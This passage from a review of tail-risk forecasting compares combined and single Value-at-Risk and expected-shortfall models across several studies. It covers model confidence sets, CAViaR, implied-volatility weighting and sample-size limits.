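The combination is at a disadvantage because Storti and Wang estimate its weights on the first test day from quantiles fitted to the same returns. Forecasts gradually replace these fitted values as the window moves forward, but some fitted values remain for most of the test. The weights may therefore favour models that fit the past closely over models that forecast well.

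### Averaging the models that survive

In *Adaptive combinations of tail-risk forecasts*, Amendola, Candila and colleagues (2024) select which models to average. They start with 32 models, including GARCH models, historical simulation with windows as short as 25 days, and versions of CAViaR that use intraday prices. Every 25 days they compute a model confidence set from the last 1,000 days and average the models in it. They test this method on about five years of returns on the S&P 500 and the Shanghai Composite, starting in January 2017.

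They forecast Value-at-Risk and expected shortfall together at the 2.5% level. If v and e are the two forecasts, both written as negative returns, the loss on a day with return r is

1(r ≤ v) × (r − v)/(τe) + v/e + log(−e) − 1,

where 1(r ≤ v) equals 1 on days when the return is at or below v and 0 on other days. If both forecasts are right, the expected loss is log(−e), which is negative for daily returns written as fractions. Lower values are better. To give a sense of scale, if returns are normal, understating both risks by 12% every day raises the expected loss by about 0.045.

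| Average joint loss | S&P 500 | Shanghai Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model in hindsight | −3.750 | −3.672 |
| Surviving models, equal weights | −3.675 | −3.623 |
| Surviving models based on smoothed losses, equal weights | −3.705 | −3.602 |
| Mean of all 32 models | −3.652 | −3.536 |
| Median of all 32 models | −3.634 | −3.509 |

Removing poor models clearly improved on averaging all 32, especially for Shanghai. But the full average was easy to beat because some of the models were very bad. Several had exceedances on about 8% of days in Shanghai, more than three times the intended rate, and three had an average loss above zero. Dropping such models by common sense might have given much of the same improvement.

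In both markets, the best single model was a version of CAViaR that uses intraday volatility. All three such versions beat every combination for the S&P 500, and two of the three did for Shanghai. Amendola and colleagues' final model confidence set over the test period kept all four of their trimmed combinations and excluded the mean and median of all the models. The evidence that trimming helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that the best single model was better than the trimmed combinations.

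It is also unclear whether a forecaster could have found that model in time. Amendola and colleagues report that no model survived in every training window. A rule that used the model with the lowest past loss might have switched away from the eventual winner, but they do not test such a rule.

They also tried weighting the survivors by past loss, which changed the average loss by at most 0.001. The survivors have similar losses, so the weights are nearly equal.

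Amendola and colleagues' attempt to emphasise recent performance is harder to interpret. They smooth each model's losses, so that today's smoothed loss is 0.94 times yesterday's smoothed loss plus 0.06 times today's loss. If the model confidence set then compares averages of the smoothed losses over the whole window, as the formulas suggest, the latest days count for less than earlier ones, because each loss also affects the smoothed values for later days and the latest losses have few or no later days to affect. Smoothing also makes neighbouring values very similar, and a test that does not fully allow for this will eliminate too many models. They did find that far fewer models survived with smoothing. The smoothed version was better for the S&P 500 and worse for Shanghai, so the results don't favour it overall.

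As described, the algorithm selects models using the same 1,000 days on which they were estimated. This favours models with more coefficients, especially CAViaR, which is fitted directly to the 2.5% level. Their advantage may not carry over to later data, but CAViaR models also did well in the test period, so the bias may have done little harm here.

### Studies in which combining did not help

Le (2024), in *Forecasting value-at-risk and expected shortfall in emerging market*, compared seven models of Vietnamese stock returns with ten ways of combining them, at several risk levels. The combinations were reasonably accurate, but one of the seven models often beat them. Combinations with optimised weights did no better than simple ones. Le also tracked relative performance over time and concluded that the combinations did poorly mainly because they forecast poorly in unstable periods.

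That explanation is plausible, because if only one model reacts quickly to a jump in volatility, an average of the models will react too slowly. Estimated weights have a similar problem, since they may be based mostly on returns from calmer markets. But the combinations were compared with a model that stood out in the test, so the result does not show that a forecaster would have done better by selecting a model in advance.

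Ratuszny (2015), in *Risk Modeling of Commodities using CAViaR Models, the Encompassing Method*, found no benefit for gold or oil from combining a CAViaR forecast with one based on implied volatility, the volatility traders expect according to option prices. The tests cover the 1% and 5% levels, both for investors who own the commodity and for those who have sold it short and lose money when the price rises. The study follows earlier work by Jeon and Taylor on the S&P 500 and the DAX. According to Ratuszny, that work found that combining the two types of forecast improved the results, whether by a simple average or by regression.

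CAViaR alone, in the version that responds equally to gains and losses, was the most satisfactory method, although combining the two forecasts looks promising because they use different information. This version passed the coverage tests in all cases except the 1% level for investors who own the commodity.

The regression-based combination sometimes had large, offsetting weights, as often happens with similar forecasts. For short positions in gold at the 1% level, it put a weight of 2.12 on the implied-volatility forecast and −0.58 on the CAViaR forecast. When Ratuszny required weights between 0 and 1 that sum to one, the weight on implied volatility was 0.83 for the same case. For gold, these restricted weights differed more between the two tails than between the 1% and 5% levels:

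| Weight on implied volatility, combined with the same CAViaR model | 1% level | 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Gold, owned | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Gold, sold short | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Oil, owned | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Oil, sold short | 0.41 | 0.22 |

This failure to find a benefit is weak evidence against averaging. The test period has only 500 days, so a correct 1% forecast would have about five exceedances. Ratuszny also judges the forecasts by coverage tests and by losses designed for regulators and banks, rather than by the pinball loss. One of these losses counts exceedances, which favours overly cautious forecasts. Another adds the cost of holding capital, but its formula does not include the quantile level. For normal returns with gold's standard deviation of 1.27%, this loss is lowest for a forecast near the 0.4% quantile, whether the forecaster wants the 1% or the 5% quantile. An average could forecast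 the right quantile more accurately and still do badly on these measures.

### Averaging versions of one model

Averaging can also reduce the error in a single model. Liu and Luger measure the scale of returns by the distance between the quantiles at levels p and 1 − p instead of by the standard deviation. Their quantile forecast is this scale, which changes daily, times a fixed quantile of past returns, each divided by its own scale. The level p need not match the level of the forecast, so a 1% forecast can, for example, use the distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles.

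Because no single quantile level p is clearly right, one study calculates the forecast with p equal to 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%, and takes the equally weighted average. In its simulations, this average was more stable and had a lower overall error than a forecast from one p or the median of the five forecasts. The benefit was greatest when returns had heavy tails.

The five forecasts come from the same returns and the same type of equation, so averaging them mostly reduces the noise in estimating the scale. It cannot correct a mistake in the equation. In one simulation, volatility responded equally to gains and losses, and returns had a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. At the 1% level, the averaged forecast had a mean absolute error of 0.148, compared with 0.103 for a GARCH model with t errors. The benefit of averaging over p is therefore not evidence that averaging different models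 is better than selecting one.

Liu and Luger also compared 28 models on eight stock indices, using 4,106 daily forecasts for each index. A version of their model that reacts differently to gains and losses had the best average rank by pinball loss at the 1%, 2.5% and 5% levels. GARCH models with a skewed t distribution came next at 1%, models based on CAViaR at 2.5%, and EGARCH with normal errors at 5%.

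Liu and Luger's model alone would have been enough for Value-at-Risk, but a forecaster without it might have had reason to use different models at different levels, as with the reversals in Hua and Manzan's S&P 500 results. The result depends partly on the score, because a GJR-GARCH model with a skewed t distribution ranked first at the 1% level when Liu and Luger scored Value-at-Risk and expected shortfall together. These rankings also come from the test period itself, and the study does not include a combination of different models or a rule for choosing among them.

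### Level, sample length and similar candidates

Combining looks most successful for the equity premium, where the quantiles lie between 10% and 90%. It looks less successful for Value-at-Risk. At 2.5%, the combinations did about as well as the best single model or worse, and in the commodity study combining brought no benefit at 1% or 5%. But the equity premium study also used quarterly data, different candidates and a score for the mean, so the quantile level may not explain the difference. Fuertes and Olmo, by contrast, found the strongest support for combining in the extreme tails.

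To isolate the effect of the quantile level, a study would have to score the same combinations at several levels. Storti and Wang could have done this with their combinations.

The number of days is a poor guide to how much data these studies had. The table shows how many outcomes would be expected to fall beyond a correct quantile forecast, both in the data used to weight or choose the models and in the test period.

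| Study | Level | In the data behind the weights or choice | In the test period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meligkotsidou and colleagues | 10% | 7, rising to 28 | 21 |
| Storti and Wang | 2.5% | 48 | 50 |
| Amendola and colleagues | 2.5% | 25 | 33 |
| Ratuszny | 5% | 55 for gold, 68 for oil | 25 |
| Ratuszny | 1% | 11 for gold, 14 for oil | 5 |

By this measure, seventy years of quarterly data give less information about the 10% quantile than eight years of daily data do about the 2.5% quantile. At the 0.5% level, Storti and Wang had nine or ten exceedances to estimate nine coefficients, so the weights could depend on little more than a few crashes.

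Even at the 2.5% level, estimating the weights adds substantially to the loss. For independent normal returns, the earlier formula implies that each coefficient estimated from 1,900 days adds about 0.19% to the expected pinball loss. Nine coefficients would add 1.7%, which is more than the 1.4% difference between picking one of Storti and Wang's candidates at random and picking the best one for each index. A rule that selects a model from past losses estimates no weights, but it has to rank the models using the same 48 exceedances. In Bayer's study, such a rule did worse than an equal average.

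In Storti and Wang's study, estimating the coefficients probably raised the loss by less than 1.7%, because many of the candidate forecasts were nearly the same. The three GJR models multiply one volatility forecast by three different constants, and the three EGARCH models do the same with theirs. On the first test day, the past forecasts within each group are almost exact multiples of one another, so the eight forecasts contain about four distinct ones. With an intercept, that leaves five coefficients to estimate, which would raise the loss by about 0.9%. In the S&P 500 test, the GJR versions based on past standardised returns and on extreme value theory had losses of 161.0 and 161.1, so choosing between them or averaging them could not have made much difference.

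Forecasts based on different information can improve a combination, but they do not do so consistently. Regressions on different economic predictors combined well for the equity premium. Implied volatility and past returns did not combine well for commodities, although Jeon and Taylor found that they did for two stock indices. In the study by Amendola and colleagues, models that used intraday prices varied so much in quality that the data source did not indicate how accurate a model would be. CAViaR models with intraday volatility were the best of all, while some other models with the same intraday data had exceedances more than twice as often as they should. A forecaster who adds an unusual candidate for variety therefore needs to check its accuracy too, especially before giving it the same weight as the others.
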